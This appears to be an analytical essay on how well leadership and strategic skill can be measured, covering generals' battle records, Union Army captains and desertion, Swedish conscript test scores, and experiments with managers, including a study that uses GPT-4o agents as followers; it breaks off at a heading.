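A general's record is harder to interpret than a forecaster's, even though a battle looks like a more direct test of strategic skill than a year's profits, because two commanders with opposing plans meet and one usually wins. Researchers have measured military skill best in captains, who don't make strategy.

### Why a general's record is hard to read

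Most generals fight very few battles. Ethan Arsht's *Napoleon Was the Best General Ever, and the Math Proves It* (2017) used more than 3,500 battles from Wikipedia, and the average general in its data fought 1.5 of them. If lasting differences between generals account for 10% of the variance in the result of a single battle, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of only 0.14 for a record of 1.5 battles and only 0.5 for a record of nine.

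The two sides are also rarely equal. Wagstaff (2017), in *How Organizational Leaders Assess Subordinates*, describes how James Abercrombie lost to the French at Fort Ticonderoga, despite outnumbering them roughly five to one, after ordering a frontal assault on fortified positions without artillery support. Few cases are this clear. Wagstaff notes that theories based on numerical superiority don't explain the historical record well, because numbers are only one of many things that decide a battle. Even after adjusting for the size of the armies, a researcher can't attribute all the remaining differences in outcomes to skill, since weapons, training, terrain and luck also contribute to them.

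The outcome of a battle also depends on the opposing general's skill, which is usually unknown. A general who lost narrowly to Napoleon may have been better than one who beat a weak opponent. Chess ratings deal with this problem because each player meets many opponents, who also play one another. Generals fight too few battles, and mostly within one war, for anyone to build a similar network of comparisons.

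Records also tend to end in defeat, because rulers dismiss generals who lose. If one defeat always ended a career, every long record would consist almost entirely of victories, even if all generals were equally good.

Fear of dismissal can distort a general's record while he is still in command. Kedziora and Stone (2009), in *Rulers and Generals*, analyse a mathematical model in which a competent general can tell whether conditions favour an attack, while an incompetent one can only guess. Favourable and unfavourable conditions are equally likely, and the ruler judges the general by what happens in battle. If attacks succeed 80% of the time in good conditions and 20% of the time in bad ones, competent generals who follow their own judgement will win 80% of their attacks, and incompetent ones 50%. A ruler who initially thinks a general is as likely to be competent as not should put the chance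 that he is competent at 62% after a victory and 29% after a defeat.

A general who expects prison or execution if he loses his post may ignore his own judgement. If the ruler already thinks well of him, he has reason to avoid battle, which could only damage his reputation. If the ruler thinks badly of him, he has reason to attack whatever the conditions, because only a victory can save him. Competent and incompetent generals therefore behave alike, so the ruler learns nothing from their results. Kedziora and Stone expect this more often in autocracies, where nothing stops a ruler from punishing a failed general, and they contrast Hitler's relationship with his generals with Churchill's.

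Finally, a general's results depend on other officers. The Dupuy Institute's *Command and Combat Effectiveness* (2017) notes that it is hard to separate a commander's effect from that of his staff and subordinates. It also suggests that most commanders fall in a broad middle category and that command may matter only at the extremes. The military historian Trevor Dupuy, a pioneer of statistical research on combat, doubted that anyone could measure a commander's individual qualities, and he never found a sponsor for further work on them.

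### Napoleon's wins above replacement

Arsht borrowed his method from baseball, where analysts estimate how many more games a team wins with a given player than it would with a readily available substitute. For each battle, his model uses the sizes of the two armies to predict the chance that a replacement general would have won. A general's score is then

score = battles won − sum of the predicted chances of winning

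A victory at even odds adds 0.5 to the score, and a defeat at even odds subtracts 0.5. Winning a battle that a replacement had only a 20% chance of winning adds 0.8.

Napoleon comes first with a score of about 16.7, far ahead of Julius Caesar on about 7.4. Napoleon won 38 of his 43 battles in the data, so his score implies that a replacement general would have been expected to win about 21 of them, almost exactly half. Assuming even odds in every battle would have given him a score of 16.5, so the adjustment for troop numbers barely changed his result. The model does not account for the opposing general or the quality of the troops, and Napoleon commanded some of the best soldiers in Europe.

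The score is a total, so it grows with the number of battles for anyone who wins more often than the model predicts. A general with a 60% chance of victory in battles where a replacement would have a 50% chance gains 0.1 per battle on average. With the same skill throughout, he can expect a score of 0.9 after nine battles and 4.3 after 43. Alexander the Great won all nine of his battles in the data but ranks below Napoleon, mainly because his career was shorter. More battles lower the score of a general who does worse than predicted. Robert E. Lee fought 27 battles, the most after Napoleon, and scored below zero.

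Dividing by the number of battles would remove this effect, but it would favour short lucky records. A general who won nine out of nine at even odds would average 0.5 per battle, compared with Napoleon's 0.39. A better approach is to shrink each average toward zero according to its reliability, as Easterly and Pennings did for national leaders. If generals account for 10% of the variance in a single battle, Napoleon's average over 43 battles has a reliability of 0.83, and the other general's average over nine has a reliability of 0.5. Napoleon's average then shrinks to 0.32 and the other general's to 0.25.

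Napoleon won 38 of 43 battles. The chance of winning at least that many by tossing a coin is about 1 in 8 million, so luck alone doesn't explain his record. But he was emperor for much of his career, and could decide when to fight, appoint his own marshals and keep his command after a defeat, which other generals could not. The ranking shows that armies under Napoleon won unusually often, and some of that must be due to the army and to his powers as head of state.

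### Competence and loyalty in the American Civil War

Researchers can combine many short records by asking whether commanders with a particular trait tend to win, instead of ranking individuals. In *Allegiance, Ability, and Achievement in the American Civil War*, Arnold, Chatagnier and Hollibaugh (2020) did this using data they compiled on more than 250 battles and biographical information on hundreds of commanders. They studied two traits, competence and loyalty. More competent commanders were associated with greater success for the Union, and more loyal commanders were associated with success for the Confederacy.

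Compiling new data was worthwhile. An earlier study by Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies' armies showed better leadership and initiative, but it relied on battle data from the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization. Wagstaff reports that later checks found most of the codings in that data to be wrong.

The Union result fits the idea that some commanders are better than others, but its value for choosing generals depends on how one judges competence. A judgement based on schooling and service before the war could help an army pick commanders in advance. But biographers tend to call victorious generals competent, so a judgement based on what they wrote afterwards will partly reflect the outcomes of the battles it is supposed to explain.

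The difference between the two sides is also hard to interpret. A general trait should help in either army, so one might expect competence to predict Confederate success too. The effect may have been too weak to detect. Confederate commanders may also have differed less in competence, which would weaken the correlation (range restriction). Loyalty could have helped because committed officers fight harder, or because the Confederate government gave the officers it trusted better troops and easier tasks.

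White (2023) repeats an argument by Arnold and colleagues that the American Civil War can inform research on later conflicts because it introduced many modern technologies and tactics. That makes the findings more relevant to modern armies, but they concern success in battle, and generals can help win a war in other ways. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Political Generals* argues that officers who owed their rank largely to political influence helped the Union win. A politician who brings in thousands of recruits and keeps a wavering state in the war may be valuable even if he commands badly.

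### Removing and replacing commanders

If commanders matter, replacing bad ones should improve results. Dan Reiter and William Wagstaff tested this on American and German divisions that fought in North Africa, the Mediterranean and western Europe between 1941 and 1945. They compared each division's performance with its commander's career. According to Wagstaff's summary in his dissertation, poor performance hastened a general's removal, and divisions did better after a new general replaced one removed for cause.

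The improvement may not be entirely due to the new commander. Armies remove generals after especially bad months, so the replacement will often arrive just as the division's luck returns to normal. The fairest comparison is with divisions that did equally badly but kept their commanders.

Wagstaff found a different pattern in Vietnam, where he examined underperforming divisions separately as well as all divisions together. Senior officers identified and removed commanders whose divisions were doing badly, but this did little to improve performance. If divisions always recovered by themselves after a bad period, a naive comparison would have shown an improvement in Vietnam too, so the contrast is some evidence that the wartime effect in Europe was real. However, good performance was harder to define in a war without front lines, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

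Armies differ greatly in how readily they remove officers. In the First World War, the American commander John Pershing relieved at least six division commanders and two corps commanders, according to HistoryNet. The army also removed some 1,400 lower-ranking officers from combat posts. Sapolsky, reviewing Thomas Ricks's *The Generals*, reports that commanders sent dozens of division and corps commanders home in the Second World War. The historian Stephen Taaffe counts just five generals relieved for failure on the battlefield in that war, according to a review of his book in the Washington Times (2012). The figures probably cover different ranks, and generals also lost their posts because of age, illness or quarrels. Treating every removal as proof of incompetence would therefore give a very different picture from counting only defeats.

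Personal connections also affect which commanders keep their posts. Wagstaff argues that Douglas MacArthur's network of protégés in Korea made it harder to remove weak commanders and harmed combat performance. In Italy, Mark Clark kept his command despite what Wagstaff calls repeated strategic blunders. Carlson (2020), in *‘The Marshall System’ in World War II, Myth and Reality*, studies six American commanders who failed, and asks why George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, relieved some generals but kept others who had underperformed.

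Choosing generals before they fight is no easier. Lloyd Fredendall was a protégé of both Marshall and Dwight Eisenhower. As a corps commander in North Africa, he built a bunker far from the front and assigned an anti-aircraft battalion to protect it. After the defeat at Kasserine Pass, the army sent him home and replaced him with George Patton. Patton had received poor evaluations early in his career, as had Chester Nimitz, who went on to command the US Pacific Fleet.

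A few famous mistakes don't prove that the army chose badly overall. In a thesis on the American divisions intended for Normandy, Rawson estimates that the army, using efficiency ratings and networking, chose successful division commanders 75% of the time. How good that rate is depends on how many of the passed-over officers would also have succeeded. If 70% would have, the system was barely better than drawing names from a list of qualified colonels and generals, but if only 30% would have, it was excellent.

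### Do generals decide wars?

Nolan (2019) argues in *Do Generals Matter?* that generals matter far less than most military history suggests. He accepts that a better general may win a battle or a campaign, but thinks long wars between major powers are usually won by the side that can absorb early defeats, mobilise its people and industry, and gather allies. Hannibal won at Cannae and Napoleon won at Austerlitz, but both lost their wars. Russia in 1812 and the Soviet Union in 1941 survived invasion because they could retreat, recover and keep fighting.

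Napoleon won 38 battles but still lost his throne. A ruler who wins nearly every battle while leading his country to defeat may be a superb tactician and a poor strategist, which is a serious objection to any ranking based on battles.

Nolan's evidence is weaker on the importance of generals in war as a whole. His argument is about protracted wars, which are the ones neither side won quickly, so it leaves out many of the cases in which bold manoeuvre worked. Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866, and Israel defeated three of its neighbours in six days in 1967. A fair test would start with every war, classify each side's plan at the outset, and count how often attempts at a quick victory succeeded. Nolan says defence and endurance have won far more often, but supports this with examples rather than a count.

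His examples would also look much the same if generals mattered a great deal but both sides had equally capable ones, because the side with more soldiers and factories would then tend to win. That side could still have done worse with Abercrombie or Fredendall in charge. Wagstaff describes how Alan Jones, who commanded an American division in 1944, left two of his three regiments on an exposed ridge in the Ardennes despite warnings. German forces surrounded them and killed or captured all but a few of the men. The United States won the war anyway, so a study that recorded only who won would leave out these losses.

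Nolan also credits "wiser leaders" who told their generals to avoid decisive battles and wear the enemy down. Choosing that plan, and persuading a country to stick to it through years of losses, is strategic skill, although it may belong to a head of government rather than a general. Rome is one of Nolan's examples of a state that won through depth and resilience. Yet Smith and Gray found that Roman emperors differed in their effect on the empire's borders, so its leaders were not interchangeable despite its great resources. Although Nolan's argument is a good reason not to infer strategic skill from battles won, it gives little reason to think that strategic choices don't matter.

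### Captains in the Union Army

Captains are much easier to study than generals because there were thousands of them in a single war, doing the same job under the same rules. In *Frontline Leadership*, Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich (2025) used records of 2.2 million Union soldiers in the American Civil War. A captain led a company of about 100 soldiers, and ten companies formed a regiment under a colonel. The researchers used the dates when soldiers joined and left to reconstruct 8,537 companies week by week, producing nearly 1.3 million weekly observations.

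The researchers judged captains by how few of their soldiers deserted. Low pay, bad food, disease and homesickness gave soldiers reasons to leave, and about 220,000 Union soldiers deserted during the American Civil War. The army executed only 147 for it. About 94% of the soldiers were volunteers, and the army was reluctant to punish them harshly for fear of discouraging others from enlisting. Captains therefore had to keep their companies together largely through respect and attention to their soldiers' needs.

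To estimate each captain's quality, the researchers fitted a model of this form:

desertions = captain + colonel + company characteristics + calendar week + chance

The company characteristics are size, type (such as infantry or cavalry), and how many of the soldiers came from the same county or country as one another and as their captain. Adjusting for the calendar week removes changes that affected the whole army, such as a hard winter. A captain's score is the difference in desertions that remains under him after these adjustments, with the sign reversed so that a higher score means fewer desertions than expected.

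They calculated the scores only from weeks without fighting, which made up about 92% of the data, and then checked whether the scores predicted desertion in battle. Otherwise, the scores would have been based partly on the same desertions they were meant to predict.

A captain's score was unrelated to his predecessor's score in the same company and to the desertion rate under that predecessor. This suggests that the scores don't mainly reflect how loyal each company's soldiers were, since successive captains of the same company would then have had similar scores. It also suggests that the army didn't send its better captains to the most troubled companies, or to the easiest ones.

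However, individual scores must be quite unreliable. Over the whole war, the average company had about three and a half captains and lost almost six soldiers to desertion, or fewer than two per captain. One soldier's decision to go home could noticeably change a captain's rating. Studies of thousands of captains can average out this noise, but the scores would not reliably identify the best captain in a regiment.

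### Better captains in battle

The researchers also studied 19 of the largest battles of the war, including Shiloh, Antietam and Gettysburg. They tracked companies day by day for a week before and after each battle and compared those that fought with those that did not. Desertion rose sharply on the day of the battle and returned to normal within about three days. Over the battle day and the next two days, desertions increased by 2.5% in companies whose captains scored above the median and by 4.3% in those whose captains scored below it.

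These percentages are easy to misread. Most companies lost nobody on most days, and a percentage increase from zero has no meaning. The researchers therefore used a function that resembles a logarithm but also works for zero:

asinh(*x*) = ln(*x* + √(*x*² + 1))

The scale converts no deserters into 0 and one deserter into 0.88. The reported 2.5% is a rise of about 0.025 on this scale, equivalent to one extra deserter in 1 of every 35 companies. A rise of 0.043 is equivalent to one extra deserter in about 1 of every 20. On this reading, better captains prevented about one desertion per 50 companies, which would hardly affect a battle.

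A separate analysis of individual soldiers seems to show a much larger effect. In that analysis, the average chance of deserting on the main day of a major battle is 3.9%, and a captain one standard deviation better lowers it by 1.6 percentage points. The 3.9% figure is hard to reconcile with the results for companies, because a typical company of 68 soldiers would lose nearly three in one day, almost half of its desertions in the entire war. The two analyses agree better in relative terms, with roughly 40% less desertion under better captains in each. It is therefore fairly well established that captains differ, but the military importance of the difference is uncertain.

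Captains' deaths provide a further check because a company that lost its captain in one battle fought the next, on average 63 days later, under a new one. When the new captain was better, desertions in that next battle fell by about 7%. Companies that lose a captain have usually been through heavy fighting, which could affect desertion in other ways, but the result remained after the researchers adjusted for earlier deaths, desertions and battle outcomes.

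Companies with better captains lost more soldiers in battle, and more of the captains themselves died in battle too, so these captains were not simply keeping their soldiers out of danger. Accidental deaths were no more common. Ferrara and colleagues also digitised 125 battle maps to measure how far each unit stood from the nearest enemy, and found that companies with better captains were no closer or further away than others. The researchers conclude that good captains led by example, which fits historians' accounts of officers who won their soldiers' trust by exposing themselves to fire.

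### Who became a good captain

| Measure | How better captains compared |
|---|---|
| Wealth, literacy and age before the war | No clear difference |
| Managerial experience before the war | No clear difference |
| Occupational income in 1860 | No clear difference |
| Occupational income in 1870 | 6.9% higher |
| Described as a hero in a biography | 1.2 percentage points more likely |
| Promotion beyond captain | No clear difference |

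*Figures are for a captain whose score was one standard deviation higher.*

Nothing in the 1860 census usefully predicted who would be a good captain. The researchers found 10,742 captains in it and compared their scores with age, wealth, literacy, occupation and other characteristics. Captains who had already worked as managers did no better than the rest. Only the length of a captain's surname had even a marginally significant relationship with the scores, and at least one of the 30 relationships tested is likely to look significant by chance.

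The poor reliability of the scores could hide some real relationships, but with so many captains, only a very weak one would go entirely undetected. A census also records little about personality and nothing about courage. The finding counts against choosing leaders by their CVs, but it leaves open whether a test of practical knowledge or judgement would have predicted success better.

Soldiers could not predict who would make a good officer either. Union volunteers could elect their officers, and early in the war the elections often became popularity contests that favoured rich or well-connected men. By 1863 the quality of junior officers was improving. Captains also learned on the job, mostly in their first 12 to 18 weeks, but the gains were small compared with the lasting differences between captains.

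Better captains had ordinary jobs before the war, but by 1870 they worked in better-paid occupations. Income here means the typical earnings in an occupation, not each captain's own earnings. Their soldiers' later incomes were no higher than anyone else's, which makes it less likely that the captains did well only because they came from prospering towns. This is modest evidence that whatever made them good captains was also useful in civilian life, although a successful service record could itself have helped them get better jobs.

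Union Army captains with better scores were no more likely to be promoted, and historians describe an army that had no clear procedure for recognising good officers. Promotion is therefore a poor measure of skill in this army, and the colonels and generals above these captains had not been selected for their ability to hold a company together.

### Cohesion is not strategy

Ferrara and colleagues found that captains accounted for more of the variation in desertion than either the colonels or the generals above them. *What makes Effective Leaders?* (Dippel and Ferrara, 2023), an earlier version of the study, likewise found that captains had the biggest effect on cohesion. Desertion is the outcome on which a captain should have the most influence, because soldiers saw their captain every day and might never speak to their general. A general's main decisions are where to send an army and when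 to fight, and desertion rates in camp are weak evidence of how well he made them, so these findings don't show that captains mattered more than generals to the war.

An army can be harder to beat when its companies stay together. *A Dynamic Theory of Battle Victory and Defeat* treats the breakdown of one side's organisation as the crucial event in a battle. In this theory, morale, discipline and coordination let an army manoeuvre, and manoeuvre does more than firepower to break down the enemy's organisation.

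But cohesion makes soldiers carry out a bad plan as faithfully as a good one. At Fort Ticonderoga, officers who kept their companies advancing would have exposed more soldiers to French fire. The higher death rates under better Union captains illustrate that holding a group together and choosing the right task for it are separate abilities. In Kotter's terms, the captains motivated people well, but somebody else set the direction.

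Military planners usually distinguish three levels of war. At the strategic level, senior commanders and politicians decide how to use a country's resources to reach a political goal. Corps and division commanders plan campaigns at the operational level, and officers such as captains fight for particular hills or bridges at the tactical level. There is less evidence about the higher levels because there were thousands of captains to compare, far fewer division commanders, and only a handful of people who directed the whole war.

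Success at one level of command may not predict success at the next. A comment quoted by the Dupuy Institute compares armies with sports teams, where junior and senior coaches probably have more similar jobs than junior and senior commanders do. The captains study can't show whether good captains make good senior commanders, because the army didn't promote its better captains any more often than the others. It also provides little evidence on whether a captain's skill carries over to another company, since only about 2% of captains moved between companies.

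*The Battalion Commander Effect* (Spain, Mukunda and Bates, 2021) found that battalion commanders in the modern US Army significantly affect whether their lieutenants, especially the most promising ones, stay in the army. The paper recommends that promotion boards consider this effect when choosing brigadier generals. Keeping talented officers is valuable to any army, but a board can learn little from it about whether a commander would attack in the right place.

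## Tests meant to identify good strategists in advance

Census records could not predict which Union captains would do well, but a test might have done better. Researchers have since tested many people on intelligence, personality and judgement, and looked at who later rose to senior posts. They have also asked people to lead small teams or play games in a laboratory, where results are easier to measure but the job is much smaller.

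### Swedish conscripts who became leaders

For decades Sweden tested nearly all its young men for military service, usually at 18. The examination included a written test of cognitive ability, scored from 1 to 9, with a 5 for the middle fifth of conscripts and a 9 for the top 4%. Better scores led to more rewarding placements, so the men had a reason to try. They also took the test before university or a career could affect the result.

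*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the scores to the later careers of men born between 1951 and 1980.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |
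| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |

The conversion to standard deviations comes from Barak and Edelman's essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, and its figures are slightly too low. Dal Bó and colleagues put mayors 0.68 and members of parliament 0.84 standard deviations above the population, so the true figures for large-firm chief executives and doctors are probably about 0.1 higher than the table shows. Either way, doctors score well above large-firm chief executives and earn a third as much.

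Conscripts who scored at least 5 on the written test also had an interview with a psychologist, who rated their potential as military leaders. The rating covered social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability. Mayors were about 0.7 standard deviations above average on this rating, while academic economists and political scientists had some of the lowest ratings among the elite occupations. The psychologist saw each man's cognitive score before the interview, which may be one reason the two scores correlate at 0.34.

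Cognitive test scores and leadership ratings both rose at each political level, from unelected candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Family background explains little of this. The gap between elected politicians and their siblings was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population on the cognitive test, and 78% as large on the leadership rating. Swedish politics therefore selects for individual qualities that an examination at age 18 can partly detect.

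*Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used the same military records to study 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a company with assets of at least 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, and fewer than a fifth of these executives were in the top 5%. The psychologists' personality rating predicted who became a chief executive better than cognitive ability did, and height predicted it too.

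Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted appointment, and found that the median large-company chief executive scored in the top 5%. But for every large-company chief executive, more than 100 men in other corporate management jobs scored above that median. A random pick from all the men above it would be a large-company chief executive less than once in 200 attempts.

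### Why an average says little about the job

It is tempting to conclude from the Swedish scores that intelligence matters more in medicine than in running a company. But a group's average on a trait depends on how the group was selected:

average on the trait = *r* × average on the overall impression

Here *r* is the correlation between the trait and the overall impression selectors use to choose candidates, and both averages are in standard deviations. If boards choose the top 1% of candidates, those chosen will average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on the overall impression. They will average 0.85 above the mean on a trait that correlates at 0.32 with that impression, and 1.2 above on a trait that correlates at 0.45.

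We would expect a correlation of 0.32 if boards gave equal weight to ten unrelated qualities. Chief executives could therefore average 0.85 on intelligence even if it was as important as any other quality in the job. Medical schools select students mainly on school grades, which depend heavily on intelligence, so doctors would score higher than chief executives even if intelligence were no more useful in medicine. Clever people may also prefer medicine to business.

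A high average among chief executives doesn't prove that a trait is useful, either. Taller Swedes were more likely to become chief executives, but height presumably doesn't improve long-term planning. Boards may favour tall candidates because they look like leaders, and could favour quick-witted ones for the same reason.

Adams and colleagues compared chief executives with one another and found that those with higher scores on the three traits ran larger companies and earned more, but the traits explained little of the variation in company size or pay. Among executives who had changed firms, the traits explained even less of the differences in company policies and performance. They accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies receive.

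Range restriction could produce much of this. In the example with ten equal qualities, suppose the boards' overall impression measures ability perfectly. Each quality correlates with ability at 0.32 in the population but at only about 0.10 among the top 1%, so intelligence could look almost irrelevant among the people appointed.

Competition for talent can also hide a trait's value. If the best executives go to the largest companies and receive higher pay, those companies may be no more profitable than smaller ones with less able executives. The weak Swedish correlations therefore don't establish how much intelligence helps a chief executive, but they do show that a board could not use these tests to choose among its finalists.

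### Intelligence, personality and practical knowledge

This problem is smaller in studies of junior leaders, because armies and companies select them less strictly. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples and found an average correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. Correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.27, which corresponds to about 7% of the variance. That correction implies that the spread of intelligence in the samples was about 77% of the spread in the wider population.

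The correlation was stronger when researchers measured a leader's intelligence by people's impressions instead of written tests, probably because people who admire a leader also assume she is clever (a halo effect). The correlation between written test scores and subjective ratings of leaders was only 0.17. *Great man or great myth*, another review, found that the link between leaders' characteristics and their effectiveness also varies with rank, type of organisation and method of measurement.

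Personality predicts leadership about as well as intelligence does. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) cite correlations of 0.16 to 0.24 between personality traits and effectiveness as a leader, but note that the reviews they cite had not tested these traits and intelligence together. If two unrelated tests each correlate at 0.21 with leadership, together they explain 8.8% of the variance. If the tests also correlate with each other at 0.34, as the two Swedish scores do, they explain only 6.6%. Adding up the published figures for intelligence and each personality trait would therefore exaggerate how well a full set of tests could predict leadership.

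Intelligence and personality tests may also miss what people learn on the job. Hedlund, Sternberg and colleagues (2003) tried to measure this practical knowledge among US Army officers who led platoons, companies and battalions. They described realistic leadership problems and asked officers to rate several possible responses. Officers scored well if their ratings were close to those of experts. The scores correlated modestly with some of the effectiveness ratings that colleagues gave the officers, and added some information beyond a test of verbal ability.

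The psychologist Linda Gottfredson argued in 2003 that Sternberg had greatly overstated the evidence for a practical intelligence separate from general intelligence. She thought his case relied on a few small studies of unusual groups and on selective reporting. Sternberg replied that a whole research programme supported his theory and that the workplace tests were only part of it. Gottfredson's objection about unusual groups is a serious one here, because the army had already selected its officers for intelligence, which gives a test of practical knowledge an advantage in any comparison with an intelligence test.

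The scoring method also penalizes officers who see a better solution than the experts, because their answers differ from the experts' answers. Such a test can identify people who have learned accepted good practice, which is useful in a platoon leader, but it may penalize the unconventional judgement for which famous strategists are admired.

### Giving each manager several teams

A laboratory experiment can avoid most of the selection problem by choosing managers at random. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (2025), Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues recruited 555 people, mostly students, and formed them into teams of one manager and two workers. Each manager led four teams of randomly assigned workers.

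Each team solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and its overall score was the lowest of its scores on the three types. The manager decided who worked on which type and could change this at any time. She could see the overall score but not which type was lowest, while each worker could see the score for the type he was working on. A manager who became absorbed in solving problems herself and stopped asking the workers questions would therefore leave people working on the wrong type.

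Everyone had taken individual tests of the same three types of problem beforehand, so the researchers could predict each team's score from its members' skills. The method treats the score as

team score = members' problem-solving skill + manager's contribution + chance

A manager's estimated contribution is the average difference between her teams' actual and predicted scores. If her four teams finish 3 points above prediction, 1 below, 2 above and 4 above, the estimate is +2. One team would not be enough, because its three members might happen to get on well. Averaging over several randomly chosen teams tends to cancel out that kind of luck, and the manager is the only person all the teams have in common.

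Weidmann and colleagues found that a manager one standard deviation above average raised her team's score by 0.22 standard deviations. Including the manager's own problem-solving raised the effect to 0.28, about the same as the effect of a one standard deviation increase in the workers' skill. Managers' results with three teams also helped predict how their fourth would do. This is good evidence that managers differ, although the estimate is imprecise. For managers chosen by lottery alone, the estimate was 0.18, with a p-value of 0.19.

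Four teams are too few to measure any one manager well. An effect of 0.22 means that managers account for about 5.5% of the variance that remains after adjusting for problem-solving skill. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average over four teams has a reliability of only 0.19, and a reliability of 0.8 would require nearly 70 teams. The experiment is much better for finding what good managers have in common than for identifying individual good managers.

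### What predicted a good manager

Among the 90 managers chosen by lottery, only two measures clearly predicted success. Raven's matrices, the reasoning test from the forecasting tournament, correlated at 0.22 with a manager's contribution, and the Assignment Game correlated at 0.23. Age, sex, work experience, extraversion and skill at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes had little or no relationship with success.

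In the Assignment Game, a player assigns imaginary workers to tasks. Suppose Ana can solve 10 numerical or 9 spatial problems in an hour, and Ben can solve 6 numerical or 2 spatial ones. Ana is better at both, but the pair will solve 15 problems if she takes the spatial ones and only 12 if she takes the numerical ones. Good players spot the better assignment even when there are many workers to compare.

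A correlation of 0.23 understates the relationship because the manager scores are so noisy. If their reliability is 0.19, the true correlation could be about 0.5. But The Economist's *Nailing the art of choosing bosses* points out that the game resembles the experiment, so we would expect people who are good at one to be good at the other. David Deming, one of the researchers, replied that this resemblance is the point, since employers can work out what a management job involves and test for it. That is a fair defence of using the game to hire middle managers, but few people could list a head of government's tasks in the same way.

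In about half the sessions, the job of manager went to the people who most wanted it. Their teams scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than those with randomly chosen managers, or about 0.10 lower after adjusting for other differences. This is weak evidence for the study's claim that self-promoters do worse. The p-value was 0.09 before the adjustments, and its calculation assumes that a manager's four teams are independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. A safer conclusion is that wanting to lead was no sign of being good at it. Those who wanted to lead were also more overconfident.

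Weidmann and colleagues estimate that managers chosen by their Assignment Game scores would perform 0.7 standard deviations better than people who put themselves forward. This figure is based on the top-scoring third of the managers chosen by lottery, about 30 people. With a correlation of 0.23 between scores and performance, the top third should beat randomly chosen managers by only about 0.25 standard deviations, so a good deal of the 0.7 probably comes from the self-promoters' poor results and from chance.

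### From the laboratory to a supermarket

To see whether the laboratory results carried over to real jobs, the researchers then found LinkedIn career histories for 73 of the managers. These managers averaged 0.25 promotions a year, and scoring one standard deviation higher in the experiment was associated with 0.16 more. The association remained after adjusting for intelligence and personality.

That is a surprisingly strong result for such a noisy measure. If the measure's reliability is 0.19, the result would mean that one standard deviation of true managerial skill adds about 0.37 promotions a year, more than doubling the usual rate. Chance may have exaggerated the relationship in this sample. Promotions are also an imperfect measure of skill, since the researchers counted a move to a similar job in a richer country as a promotion, and bosses may promote people for other reasons.

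The researchers also ran a harder test, comparing store managers' scores with sales at a South American retailer with 500 grocery stores. They tested 225 managers and had enough data to make the comparison for 94. They estimated each manager's effect on sales from how sales changed as managers moved between stores. A manager who scored one standard deviation higher on the Assignment Game had an estimated effect 0.19 standard deviations higher. Scores on Raven's matrices, which had predicted success in the laboratory, had no relationship with sales.

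The study reports that skills, age, sex and experience explain about 24% of the differences between store managers, but the analysis also allows for differences between groups of stores, which account for most of the explained variance. With Raven's matrices as the only test, the figure is 14.5%, although the matrices themselves did not predict these differences. Replacing them with the Assignment Game raises it to 17.7%, so the game adds about 3 percentage points.

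The study's researchers estimated that a manager one standard deviation above average raises a store's sales by 25%, or $4.1 million a year, which is probably too high. They looked at sales after the arrival of managers whose estimated effects were higher than those of the managers already there, but they had estimated those effects from the same sales figures. If sales happen to rise soon after a manager arrives, she is more likely to be classified as a good manager, and the same rise is then counted as evidence of what good managers do. The link with the Assignment Game doesn't have this flaw, because scores on the game don't depend on sales.

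In the laboratory, the best managers noticed problems, kept people motivated and gave them suitable work. Supermarket managers who did well on the Assignment Game were better at keeping products in stock. These results show a measurable skill that matters in a real business, but it is management in Kotter's sense rather than strategy, which headquarters set for the chain.

### Replacing human followers with AI

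Bringing hundreds of people to a laboratory in groups of three is expensive. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested whether AI agents could replace the human followers. Each of 249 leaders worked with six teams of three people and six teams of three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half the leaders started with the human teams.

The teams solved puzzles in which every member held some clues that nobody else had. In one, the team had to identify a rare fish and the virus making it ill. One clue might rule out a species, while another might be true but irrelevant. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to ask the right questions before time ran out and then give a probability for each possible answer. If the clues ruled out three of five species and left the other two equally likely, the best answer was 50% for each.

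Leaders made a much bigger difference here than in the manager experiment. A leader one standard deviation more skilled at leading raised the team's score by about 0.65 standard deviations, or 0.55 after adjusting for the leader's typing speed, intelligence and skill at solving such puzzles alone. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, while those one standard deviation below average solved 10%. The effect is larger partly because the task gives the leader so much control. Every message passes through her, and she alone submits the answer.

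The larger effect makes a person's score much more reliable. If leaders account for about 42% of the variance in results on a single puzzle (0.65 squared), an average over six puzzles has a reliability of about 0.81, compared with 0.19 for an average over the four teams in the manager experiment.

Leaders' scores with AI followers correlated at 0.67 with their scores with human followers, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement error. Some of this correlation arises because people who are good at logic puzzles do well with any followers. After adjusting for such skills, the correlation was 0.52, or 0.69 with the correction. Good leaders asked more questions and took more turns in conversation with both kinds of followers, but they did not write more words.

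A warmer tone was associated with better results only in human teams, so an AI test may miss some of what makes a person good at leading people. However, it costs only $23 per leader instead of $114.

The high correlation means that AI agents can stand in for human followers on this type of puzzle, but not that the puzzles predict who will lead well at work. The researchers call a comparison with real-world success a crucial next step. The two experiments also gave different results on what makes a good leader. Skill at reading emotions correlated at 0.45 with success in leading human teams through the puzzles, but at −0.02 with success among the lottery managers. The difference could come from the noisy scores in the manager experiment or the use of a newer test of emotion, but different tasks may also need different kinds of leaders.

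### Guessing two-thirds of the average

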